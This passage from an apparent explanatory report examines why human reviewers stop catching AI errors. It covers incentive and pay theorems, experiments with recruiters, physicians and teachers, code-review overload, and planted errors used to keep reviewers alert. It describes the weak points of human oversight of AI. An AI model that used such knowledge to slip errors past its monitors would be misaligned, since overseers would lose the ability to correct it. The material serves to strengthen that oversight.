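Paying reviewers for correct results instead of penalising missed errors would be expensive. Suppose the insurer established the right decision on every file and paid the reviewer a fixed sum for each file that left her desk correct. If she approves everything unread, 98% of her files are correct, compared with 99.6% if she checks. Checking raises her chance of being paid by 1.6 percentage points, so each correct file has to earn her at least $70 to cover the $1.12 that checking and flagging cost her. For 100 files a day, that comes to nearly $7,000, almost all of it for decisions that the software got right by itself. At an error rate of 0.2%, the total would exceed $63,000 a day.

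Nobody would pay this much, but a better scheme might cost less. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li ask whether any scheme can avoid the problem if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct. They define q(e) as the chance that a person making effort e corrects an AI error. If the AI errs with probability p, the accuracy of the final output is 1 − p + p·q(e).

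Their assumptions are fairly general. Effort has diminishing returns, and full effort detects every error. The person knows the error rate and the pay rule, and chooses the level of effort that is best for her. Pay can never be negative. Pay for one task may depend on chance and on the results of other tasks, so the theory covers random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with colleagues' answers.

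Theorem 3.1 assumes that pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and that the person cares only about her average pay. To keep her effort above some minimum level, expected pay per task must be at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on that minimum. If the error rate falls tenfold, this lower limit on pay rises tenfold. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

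Theorem 3.2 covers any rule under which another correct result never reduces pay. For a person who cares only about average pay, expected pay must be at least C·log(1/p), which grows much more slowly than 1/p as the error rate p falls. When p falls from 2% to 0.2%, log(1/p) rises by about 60%, whereas 1/p rises tenfold. The required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, and it can grow faster for someone who values each extra dollar less than the last.

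The proof relies on how little a reviewer's effort can change her accuracy. If the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, a reviewer who makes no effort has an accuracy of 1 − p and a perfect reviewer has an accuracy of 1, so effort can raise accuracy by at most p. To make effort worthwhile, pay must rise over that range with a slope of at least C/p, for some constant C. A straight-line rule has the same slope everywhere, and pay can't start below zero, so it must rise at this rate from zero accuracy and reaches roughly C/p at perfect accuracy.

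A curved rule can be cheaper because it stays almost flat at low accuracy and becomes steep only near the top. But in the proof, the same rule has to sustain effort at every error rate, so its slope at accuracy x must be at least C/(1−x). Adding up these slopes from zero to an accuracy close to 1 gives the logarithm.

Requiring one rule to work at every error rate is more restrictive than it may appear. An insurer that knew the error rate was 0.2% could offer a single bonus for a batch of 500 files without any errors. A reviewer who read nothing would earn it about 37% of the time, when the software got all 500 files right, compared with about 82% if she checked every file. A bonus of around $1,120 would make checking worthwhile for her, at an average cost to the insurer of less than $2 per file. The insurer would have to rewrite the rule with longer batches whenever the software improved,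 but the cost per file needn't grow without limit.

A batch bonus has serious problems, though. The insurer has to find out the right decision on all 500 files, which means paying for the review twice. And after a week's work, a careful reviewer would miss the bonus almost one time in five because of an error she couldn't see. The theorems are best read as a warning against setting a pay scheme once and leaving it unchanged while the software improves.

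The rule that pay can't be negative also matters. If the insurer could fine reviewers for missed errors, the arrangement would cost little on average, because careful reviewers rarely miss anything and would seldom be fined. But the fine would have to grow in proportion to 1/p, and few claims reviewers could pay $6,325. Yin, Su and Li instead propose planting known errors among the tasks, so that the incentive depends on how often the employer plants them.

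### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua ran an early test of this theory in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform and paid each for one hour's work. They had to decide which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job deserved an interview, judging them only by their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

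Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications, with feedback on each, and the remaining 32 counted. Besides their hourly rate, which averaged about $40, they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

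His main comparison is between the 75% and the 85% AI. (The percentages for correct decisions below come from adding his estimated effects to the average of the group without AI.)

| Group | Correct decisions | Accuracy on a 10-point scale | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% AI | About 75.4% | About 7.37 | About 30 |
| 85% AI | About 74.4% | About 7.16 | About 19 |

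The evidence on effort is strong. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the more accurate one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed the AI's advice much less often, but they didn't open significantly more sections of the applications. Recruiters with the more accurate AI, which was right 85% of the time, took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference in time came from the less accurate AI slowing people down.

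The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but the gap in correct decisions is only one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p-value 0.52). The 10-point scale, which also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, shows a clearer difference, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the control variables. This is suggestive, and Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, but basing a purchasing decision on it would be risky.

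Retellings often claim more than the data support. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua estimated that recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

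Another problem with concluding from the experiment that people approve too much is that the recruiters who used the better AI must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. The AI was right in about 85% of cases, but they were right in only about 74%. If they had accepted every recommendation unread, they would have been right more often than every group except the one with near-perfect AI. Paying them to look harder might have helped if it had improved their judgement, but merely encouraging them to disagree would have made things worse.

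The recruiters' situation also differed from the claims reviewer's. The recruiters could earn a reward for accuracy and faced no threat of blame, and their AI was wrong in 15% or 25% of cases. With an error rate of 2%, a careful person has far fewer errors to find, so the temptation to skip checks should be stronger, but the experiment didn't test this.

Dell'Acqua's model predicts something like the dip in the claims example, where slightly better software led to more misses. In his model, a recruiter who makes an effort always decides correctly, but she makes an effort only if the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. Her decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because she does all the work, or if the AI is perfect, but they are worse in between.

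The study still appears to be a working paper. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, published by Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, cites the 2022 version and calls the results "clear and striking". That description fits the results for the time people spent, but not for their accuracy.

There appears to be no direct replication of Dell'Acqua's study. The closest later test is an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Participants made less effort when the AI was confident in its prediction, which supports Dell'Acqua's result on effort. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information.

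An earlier study by Moehring and others supports the same conclusion. According to Wharton Human AI Research, hundreds of professional radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They used its predictions but gave them too little weight. So people can put in too little effort and still disagree with a machine too often. An employer shouldn't assume that reviewers who overrule the software have checked it carefully.

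### Pride, concern and mistaken beliefs

The three-option calculation leaves out any reason to check that doesn't come from the employer. Many reviewers would feel bad about wrongly refusing a sick person's claim even if nobody ever found out. If avoiding such an error is worth $70 to a reviewer, she checks every file without any penalty when the error rate is 2%. At 0.2%, it would have to be worth about $632, because she now reads 625 files for every person she helps. Concern for claimants, like blame, therefore gives reviewers less reason to check as software improves.

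Professional pride may last longer. Some people dislike putting their name to a file they haven't read, whether or not it contains an error. In the example, a reviewer who would pay slightly more than $1.12 to avoid this feeling checks every file, and that threshold barely changes when the error rate falls. An employer that wants to preserve this motive should avoid quotas that force people to sign unread files, since they may get used to it. Knowledge at Wharton, however, says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The recruiter experiment doesn't show which view is right, because it didn't measure such motives separately from the bonus.

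The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In practice she acts on her estimate of it. If she thinks the software is wrong in 0.2% of cases when the true figure is 2%, it will take an expected penalty of $632 to make her check, although $70 would be enough if she knew the true rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* examines this kind of misperception and argues that it helps determine whether a better AI improves joint results. Huang and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold even when workers misjudge what the AI can do.

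In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underestimate an AI make better decisions with it, because their distrust leads them to do work they would otherwise have skipped. This result depends on his assumption that effort always produces the right answer, but it often doesn't, as the radiologists showed.

False beliefs about the error rate are also harder to correct once a reviewer has stopped checking. A claims reviewer who reads all 100 of her daily files finds one or two errors a day if the error rate is 2%, and about one every six days if it is 0.2%, so she would soon notice if an update made the software ten times worse. A colleague who approves everything unread would have to wait for complaints, which may take months to arrive. An employer could regularly tell reviewers how often the software has been wrong, using a sample of files that somebody else has checked. This gives reviewers a reason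 to check if the rate is higher than they thought, but if it is lower they will check less, and the employer has to decide whether the review is still worth paying for.

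## Checking whether more effort would catch more errors

The claims example has so far assumed that a reviewer who checks a wrong decision notices the error 80% of the time. Few employers are likely to know this figure for their own reviewers, yet it largely determines whether new bonuses or penalties will achieve anything. Incentives can persuade a reviewer to read a file more carefully, but claimants benefit only if the reviewer then catches more errors.

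Suppose the software's errors are so hard to see that she notices only 20% of them, however hard she looks. She then has to read 250 files to find one error, instead of 62.5, and checking is worthwhile for her only if the expected penalty per miss is above $257.50. Even if she checks everything, 1.6% of files are wrong after her review, compared with 2% if she reads none. The range of penalties that make her check is also much narrower. Above about $404, she does better by flagging every file, because reading them does so little to protect her from penalties. An insurer that kept raising the penalty would get many false flags and hardly any extra protection for claimants.

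### A test of effort and ability

An insurer can run a fairly simple experiment to find out whether reviewers miss errors for lack of effort. Experienced staff first establish the right decision on each of a set of old files. The insurer then randomly assigns the files and a sample of reviewers to two groups, so that neither group gets easier cases. One group works with its normal quota and pay, while reviewers in the other get as much time as they want, every document they ask for and a reward large enough to matter to them. The insurer then compares the share of errors each group catches.

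The results might look like one of these invented cases:

| Caught in normal work | Caught with ample time and high stakes | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Reviewers can find the errors but lack the time or a reason to look | Change the workload or the incentives |
| 30% | 35% | Reviewers don't recognise the errors, or the file doesn't reveal them | Improve training or documents, or use other reviewers |
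| 75% | 80% | Reviewers already catch most of what they can | Leave pay alone |

In the first case, the insurer still doesn't know whether the time or the money led reviewers to catch more errors. It can find out by testing a third group with ample time and ordinary pay. If that group also catches 80% of the errors, the insurer needs a smaller quota and doesn't have to pay the bonus.

The insurer also has to count false flags, since a reviewer who flags every file in the test will catch every error. Of the claims reviewer's 100 daily files, 98 are right. If she wrongly flags 5% of those, she raises about five false flags a day and catches at most two errors.

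Collecting enough errors is harder. At an error rate of 2%, the insurer needs 5,000 files to get 100 errors. It could save work by using a set in which a third of the decisions are wrong, but reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder than they do at work, so the results would show what they can do at their best. To measure normal work, the insurer has to place known errors in the ordinary queue at close to their usual frequency, which takes longer.

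### Rare errors are easier to miss

Laboratory experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to people becoming less willing to report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed the same. Several attempts to make them more willing failed, but short periods of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

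Paying reviewers for the errors they catch may help too. Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona varied how often a target appeared and what participants gained or lost by detecting or missing it. They reported in 2009 that larger rewards for detection could make up for rarity. But if rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, a reward probably works by getting them to report one on weaker evidence, which would increase false flags as well as catches. The participants also searched pictures for a familiar object, whereas a claims reviewer has to read documents and know the policy.

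If rarity affects claims reviewers similarly, better software leaves fewer errors, and reviewers are more likely to miss each one. Suppose the detection rate fell from 80% to 60% as the error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%. The expected penalty needed to make the reviewer check would then be about $841, instead of the $632 calculated earlier.

### Errors that a bonus doesn't reveal

A bonus doesn't necessarily make people better at checking an AI's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports and asked them to check a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each one. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone earned £1.95, and a random half could win another £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The workers who could win the bonus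 were no more accurate than the others on the seven tables that counted, four of which had a wrong figure.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that the task was too hard for extra motivation to help. The bonus was certainly small. A worker with average chances could expect 7.5 pence from it for about nine minutes of work on the tables. The result therefore doesn't show that a substantial bonus would fail.

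Workers also seem to have missed some errors because those errors were harder to detect. They caught 82% of the errors in which the supposed AI had mixed up digits, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though a summary of those rules was at the bottom of every screen.

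An insurer should break its test results down by type of error. Its reviewers might notice nearly every wrong date but hardly any misread exclusion clauses. A bonus would then mostly pay for catching wrong dates, and the insurer would need to train its reviewers or bring in a specialist to catch the misread clauses.

Time spent on the tables also had almost no simple correlation with accuracy in this study. After the researchers adjusted for workers' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower workers caught more errors but also raised more false flags. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the study measured. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, which suggests that an employer might gain more from choosing reviewers carefully than from offering a small bonus. However, fewer than half of the workers had answered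 the questions about attitudes, and those attitudes were not randomly assigned.

A little extra work had a clearer effect than the bonus. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure each time they flagged an entry. These workers flagged less often, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false flags, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. This fits the claims example, where a reviewer weighs the effort of flagging against the risk of missing an error.

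### Doctors who had time and still followed a failing AI

Even trained people with plenty of time can fail to correct a system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report a trial in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* in which 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording as often as they liked. An AI gave a recommendation on each recording, and the physicians had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

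The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI seemed to become less accurate. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before judging each recording. The other half judged the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

The physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone, and 58% of the time in the last. In the last block, physicians who saw the AI's recommendation before judging were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

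The initial answers of those who judged first did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated. These answers were often right, but people gave them up too readily when they saw a wrong recommendation. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first is a common remedy for uncritical agreement, but it didn't improve the final decisions in this trial. The evidence that it does harm is weaker. The gap between the groups in the last block was 12.5 percentage points, but the spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 14 points.

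Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI.

The trial doesn't report any payment for accuracy, so it can't show what a bonus would have done. A bonus might well have made matters worse, because a physician who wants to be right, doubts her own ear and believes the AI is 96% accurate has good reason to follow it. She would have needed to know that the figure was out of date, which is another reason to keep reviewers informed of the current error rate.

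These results may not carry over to other work. The physicians had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. Few systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture of each recording as an extra warning that something was wrong, which makes it harder to say how much of the drop came from the AI's wrong recommendations.

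### Errors that reviewers could have corrected

Ability was much less of an obstacle in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which asked 1,339 Greek teachers to reconsider a grade of 5 out of 10. A list next to the student's work showed which of the five answers were right, so any teacher could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The study randomly assigned each teacher to read that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5.

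When the student deserved an 8, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if a colleague had supposedly given the 5, and 1.6 points away if an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the estimated difference between the two labels was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the student deserved a 2, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

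Teachers therefore accepted unduly harsh grades more readily from an AI than from a colleague, but they still corrected some of the AI's error. The 5 was three points away from the fair grade in both versions, and on average teachers removed nearly half of that error when the AI had been too harsh and over a third when it had been too lenient. They also left a large part of the error when they thought a colleague had made it, so distrusting machines would have solved only a small part of the problem.

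An incentive to be accurate might help here, because the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, however well the teacher had graded. But some teachers may have departed from the fair grade on purpose. Several commented that they take a student's illness or family circumstances into account when grading. Teachers were assigned a label at random, so this can't easily explain why the AI label made a difference, but it may explain some of the remaining distance from the fair grade under both labels. An insurer that runs its own test should ask reviewers why they left an error uncorrected before concluding that they were careless.

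Reviewers can also give a system's predictions too little weight, as the radiologists mentioned earlier did. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that these radiologists treated the AI's predictions as if they were statistically independent of their own information. More effort is unlikely to correct this mistake, but contextual information did improve the radiologists' performance. For the claims reviewer, the equivalent might be a letter from the claimant's doctor, which an insurer could add to the file before trying bonuses.

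### Comparing the time allotted with the time needed

If giving reviewers ample time is enough on its own to make them catch more errors, the employer has a workload problem. The employer may not welcome this finding, since it probably bought the system to save time. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports on a UK trial in which universities and colleges used AI to help mark students' work. Initial results suggest that academics who stay in control of the marking may not save any time in the long run.

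Software companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program.) The company reached the goal after ten months, with the help of AI tools that wrote much of the code.

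The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. With twice the load, they probably did not read each change as carefully as before, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. This is some evidence that less human review would not quickly add many obvious faults to the program. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch, or the human reviewers had not been catching many.

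Flat revert rates don't show that the number of misses stayed the same, though, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. They would revert ten of every 1,000 merged changes if 20 were faulty and they discovered half of those, or if 40 were faulty and they discovered a quarter. Developers could well be less likely to discover a fault when fewer people read the code. Some faults, such as security holes, can also go unnoticed for a long time, and the study ended in the month when output reached its target, so faults in the latest changes had little time to show up.

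The study also cannot isolate the effect of review, because the code may have got better or worse as the AI tools changed over the same period, and nobody randomly assigned code changes to more or less careful reviewers. A company that wants to know what its reviewers now miss would need someone to thoroughly examine a sample of approved changes.

Public code review shows a similar strain, at least where a few accounts submit a great deal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Throughout the period, another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) that had no visible signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. For the accounts that submit the most, the rate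 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The number of pull requests an account submits may therefore matter more than whether an AI wrote the code.

Each review can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers did 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. An employer that bases a quota on how long it took to review human work may be asking for more than its reviewers can do.

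Many companies respond by having another AI do part of the review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume, and its results don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem. The comparison is a weak test because developers who are already overwhelmed may be more likely to use AI. Still, an employer shouldn't raise its reviewers' quota just because it has bought them an AI assistant. It can repeat the effort test with the assistant to see whether reviewers catch more errors in the same time.

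### Reviewing fewer, better-chosen files

An employer that can't afford more reviewers can have its existing ones read fewer files more carefully. Whether this helps depends on how it chooses the files. Suppose the test shows that reviewers catch 50% of errors in four minutes and 80% in ten. The claims reviewer has about 400 minutes a day for checking. She can spend four minutes on each of the 100 files and catch, on average, one of the day's two errors, or she can spend ten minutes on each of 40 files.

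If somebody picks the 40 files at random, they contain 0.8 errors on average and she catches 0.64, so she would catch more if she kept reading everything quickly. Reading fewer files catches more errors only if the 40 contain more than 62.5% of all the errors.

Good selection can easily achieve that if the insurer knows where its software is weak. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 files concerned a type of treatment on which the software was wrong 9% of the time. On average, those 20 files contain 1.8 of the day's two errors. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each, she catches 1.44 errors in 200 minutes, more than she would catch by rushing through all 100 files in a full day.

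Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study supports dividing the work in this way. They concluded in an earlier version (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The insurer's reviewers would then decide the 20 difficult files themselves, without seeing the software's answer, and leave most of the others to the software. Ten minutes may no longer be enough, because reviewers would be making decisions rather than approving them.

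The insurer can choose files by the type of treatment, the sum at stake or the software's uncertainty, which it can gauge, for instance, by running the software several times on the same file and checking whether the answers differ. It could also limit a bonus to the uncertain cases. Uncertainty is a useful signal, but it won't pick out errors where the software is confident. The sum at stake can mislead too, because a small refused claim may matter more to a poor claimant than a large one does to the insurer.

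Some employers can't leave the easy cases to software because a rule requires a person to make the decision, as the Cigna patients' plans did. They have to either hire enough reviewers to read every file or change the rule openly.

Even where selection is allowed, reviewers should keep reading a random sample of the files it leaves out. In the example, the software is wrong on 0.25% of those files. If 20 reviewers each read ten of them a day and catch 80% of the errors, they will find about two in a five-day week. If an update to the software raised the error rate on these files to 2%, they would find about three a day, and the insurer would soon know that its selection no longer worked.

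## Measuring reviewers with planted errors and repeat reviews

An employer can't pay reviewers for catching errors or penalise them for missing errors until it can tell which decisions were wrong, and its own impression of its reviewers is unreliable. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their hiring managers were meaningfully involved in decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

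An employer can look for misses in three ways, each with its own cost and blind spots.

| Method | Main cost | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors: known wrong decisions placed in the ordinary queue | Preparing the cases, and the time reviewers spend on them | Each reviewer's catch rate, within days or weeks | False flags, and kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
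| An independent second review of a random sample of approvals | A full check of every file in the sample | Real misses, and roughly how common they are | Errors that both people overlook |
| Later outcomes, such as appeals | Little, because complaints arrive anyway | Some real misses and the harm they did | Errors that nobody contests, including most overpayments, and anything recent |

Appeals are the cheapest source, and an insurer should record them, but they are too few and too late to determine anyone's pay.

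### What a second review finds

Suppose a colleague rereads 500 files that the claims reviewer approved, about a week of the reviewer's work. At four minutes each, this takes 33 hours. If the reviewer checked every file, about 0.4% of them are still wrong, and a colleague who notices 80% of errors will find one or two. If the reviewer approved the files without reading them, the colleague will find about eight.

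A second review can therefore expose someone who has stopped reading the files. It is much worse at distinguishing a reviewer who notices 80% of errors from one who notices 60%, because the colleague would find an average of 1.6 misses by the first and 3.2 by the second. If the software is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the colleague will most likely find no misses, whether or not the reviewer opened the files.

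The colleague's job is also more tedious than the reviewer's, because the reviewer has already caught most of the errors. If rare errors are easier to miss, the colleague will miss a larger share of them and have even less reason to look. Laboratory evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which having two people search the same images reduced the extra misses that come with rare targets, and another in which it didn't. They add that using two people may be too expensive in real workplaces.

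A second review is more informative if the colleague reads files without knowing what the reviewer decided. Suppose both read the same 750 files. The reviewer catches 12 errors, and the colleague catches ten, eight of which the reviewer also caught. This suggests that the reviewer catches about 80% of all errors, so her 12 catches imply about 15 errors in total. Together they caught 14, so they both missed about one. This estimate is too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because both of them will miss those.

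Unlike planted errors, second reviews also find real mistakes, which the insurer can correct for the claimant and use to estimate how often the software is wrong.

### Planting errors so that checking stays worthwhile

Planted errors can serve as an incentive as well as a measurement. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li propose such a scheme to get around their theorems about pay for correct results. For each task, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer with probability ρ (rho) and otherwise lets it work normally. The employer knows the right answer to every planted task and pays a bonus b whenever the person corrects a planted error. The person knows ρ and b but not which tasks are planted, and she decides how hard to work before finding out.

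She then chooses the effort e at which

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is her expected gain from a little more effort. It is the product of the chance that the task is planted, the value μ(b) she attaches to the bonus, and the rate q′(e) at which effort raises her chance of correcting an error. The right side, c′(e), is the added burden of that effort. She gains by working harder if the left side is larger, and by easing off if it is smaller.

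The AI's own error rate, p, doesn't appear in the equation. In Yin, Su and Li's simplest illustration, the chance of correcting an error equals effort, e, effort costs e²/2, and the person values money at face value. Her best level of effort is then ρb, the share of planted tasks times the bonus. If 5% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 16 units, she makes 80% of full effort, whether the AI errs once in 50 tasks or once in a million. Doubling the share of planted tasks raises effort as much as doubling the bonus.

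Random checks of ordinary tasks wouldn't achieve this, because she could still earn most of the money by agreeing with the AI.

In the claims example, suppose the insurer pays the same bonus, B, for planted and real catches, and the reviewer faces no penalty for misses. Without planted errors, she reads an average of 62.5 files per catch and spends $7.50 on the flag, so B must be at least $70. If the insurer plants five errors among her 100 daily files, and there are about two real errors as well, she catches about 5.6 of the seven by checking everything. That is one catch for every 18 files, so a bonus of about $25 is enough. If the software became almost perfect, she would still catch four planted errors a day, or one for every 25 files, so the bonus would need to be $25 + $7.50 = $32.50.

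| Share of files planted | Bonus needed at p = 2% | Bonus needed at p = 0.2% | Bonus needed as p approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $632 | Rises without limit |
| 1% | $49 | $112 | $132.50 |
| 5% | $25 | $32 | $32.50 |
| 10% | $18 | $20 | $20 |

A smaller bonus per catch can still cost the insurer more in total. At an error rate of 2%, the insurer would pay about $142 a day for 5.6 catches at $25 each, compared with $112 for 1.6 catches of real errors at $70. The extra $30 compensates the reviewer for flagging the four planted errors. Both schemes cost far less than paying for every correct file, which would cost $7,000 a day.

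The better reason to plant errors is to make the payments regular and easy to verify. At an error rate of 0.2% without planting, the reviewer would earn $632 about once every six days, and only if somebody confirmed that her flag was right. With 5% planted, she would earn about $32 four times a day, mostly for errors the insurer already knows about. The insurer also wouldn't have to change the bonus each time the software improved.

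It could go further and pay only for planted catches, as Yin, Su and Li do. Nobody would then have to establish the right decision on a real file before paying the reviewer. At an error rate of 2%, the bonus would have to be about $35, because she would earn nothing for flagging real errors. She would still flag them, since she couldn't tell which errors were planted, but she might feel cheated when she saved a real claimant from a wrong decision and got no bonus.

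Planting errors also takes working time. The reviewer spends 20 minutes checking five planted files and another 40 filling in forms for four flags, a total of an eighth of her day. The insurer can avoid most of the form-filling if the screen reveals a planted error as soon as she flags it. But the insurer should make her say what is wrong first, because otherwise she could click "flag" on every file to find out which ones are planted.

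No one has tested the scheme in Yin, Su and Li's paper on real reviewers. They ran simulations on several datasets, including a post-election survey and a study of proteins, in which each reviewer corrected errors at random with the probability their model predicts. On the survey data, the scheme reached a given statistical precision for about 80% less money than other ways of spending the budget, and on the protein data for about 70% less. It also did better than the alternatives when simulated reviewers made only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort. The scheme therefore tolerates some mistakes in the model, but how reviewers who are tired would respond to a $32 bonus is not yet known.

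### Making convincing planted errors

Yin, Su and Li describe two ways to make a planted error. The employer can alter a correct output, for example by changing a figure or a sentence, or reuse a past case in which the AI was wrong and somebody corrected it. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. Past mistakes look natural, but the supply is limited. They also include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so an insurer that relied only on them would never test its reviewers on the kinds of error that everyone has missed so far. Mixing the two methods helps, and the second reviews can add new mistakes to the supply.

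When the output is an amount, the size of the planted error matters. If the insurer plants a $3 error in a payment, a careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass. If it adds two zeros, she will notice without reading the file. Yin, Su and Li argue that a planted error can be easier to correct than a real one, as long as finding it takes the same careful reading.

Good planted errors take more work than one might expect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI systems could find 100 errors that researchers had inserted into scientific papers, ten in each. The first errors were too easy to find for the test to be useful. Making better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. In a claims file, the equivalent might be a missing letter that a careful reader would expect to see.

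Some planted errors also turn out not to be errors. *Tampered ML* (2026), another test of AI systems, had people vet its planted flaws in experiment designs. They saw the original and the altered design side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. An insurer could have two experienced colleagues vet its planted errors the same way and discard any case on which they disagree. Otherwise it may mark a reviewer down for approving a defensible decision.

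### How many planted errors it takes

A catch rate measured on a few cases depends heavily on luck. If a reviewer catches 20 of 25 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points in either direction. (The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 25, which is 8 points, and the margin is about twice that.) At five planted errors a day, 25 cases take a working week. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or about a month.

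Weekly rankings would therefore be unfair. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average has about a 5% chance of catching 16 or fewer out of 25 in a given week. In a team of 20 equally good reviewers, the chance that at least one scores that low is over 60%. A manager who warned the lowest scorer each week would mostly be warning people for bad luck.

Comparing two groups takes even more cases. To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, the insurer needs about 80 planted cases in each group. That gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 per group. To collect 80 real errors per group instead, the insurer would need 4,000 files per group at an error rate of 2%, or 40,000 at 0.2%.

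Up to a point, the total number of times reviewers see a planted file matters more for the statistics than the number of different files. Twenty reviewers can each see the same 25 planted files, which saves a lot of preparation, but the result then depends heavily on whether those 25 are easy. Reviewers also talk to each other, so the insurer should show each file to all of them on the same day or retire it quickly.

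### Trialling a new scheme

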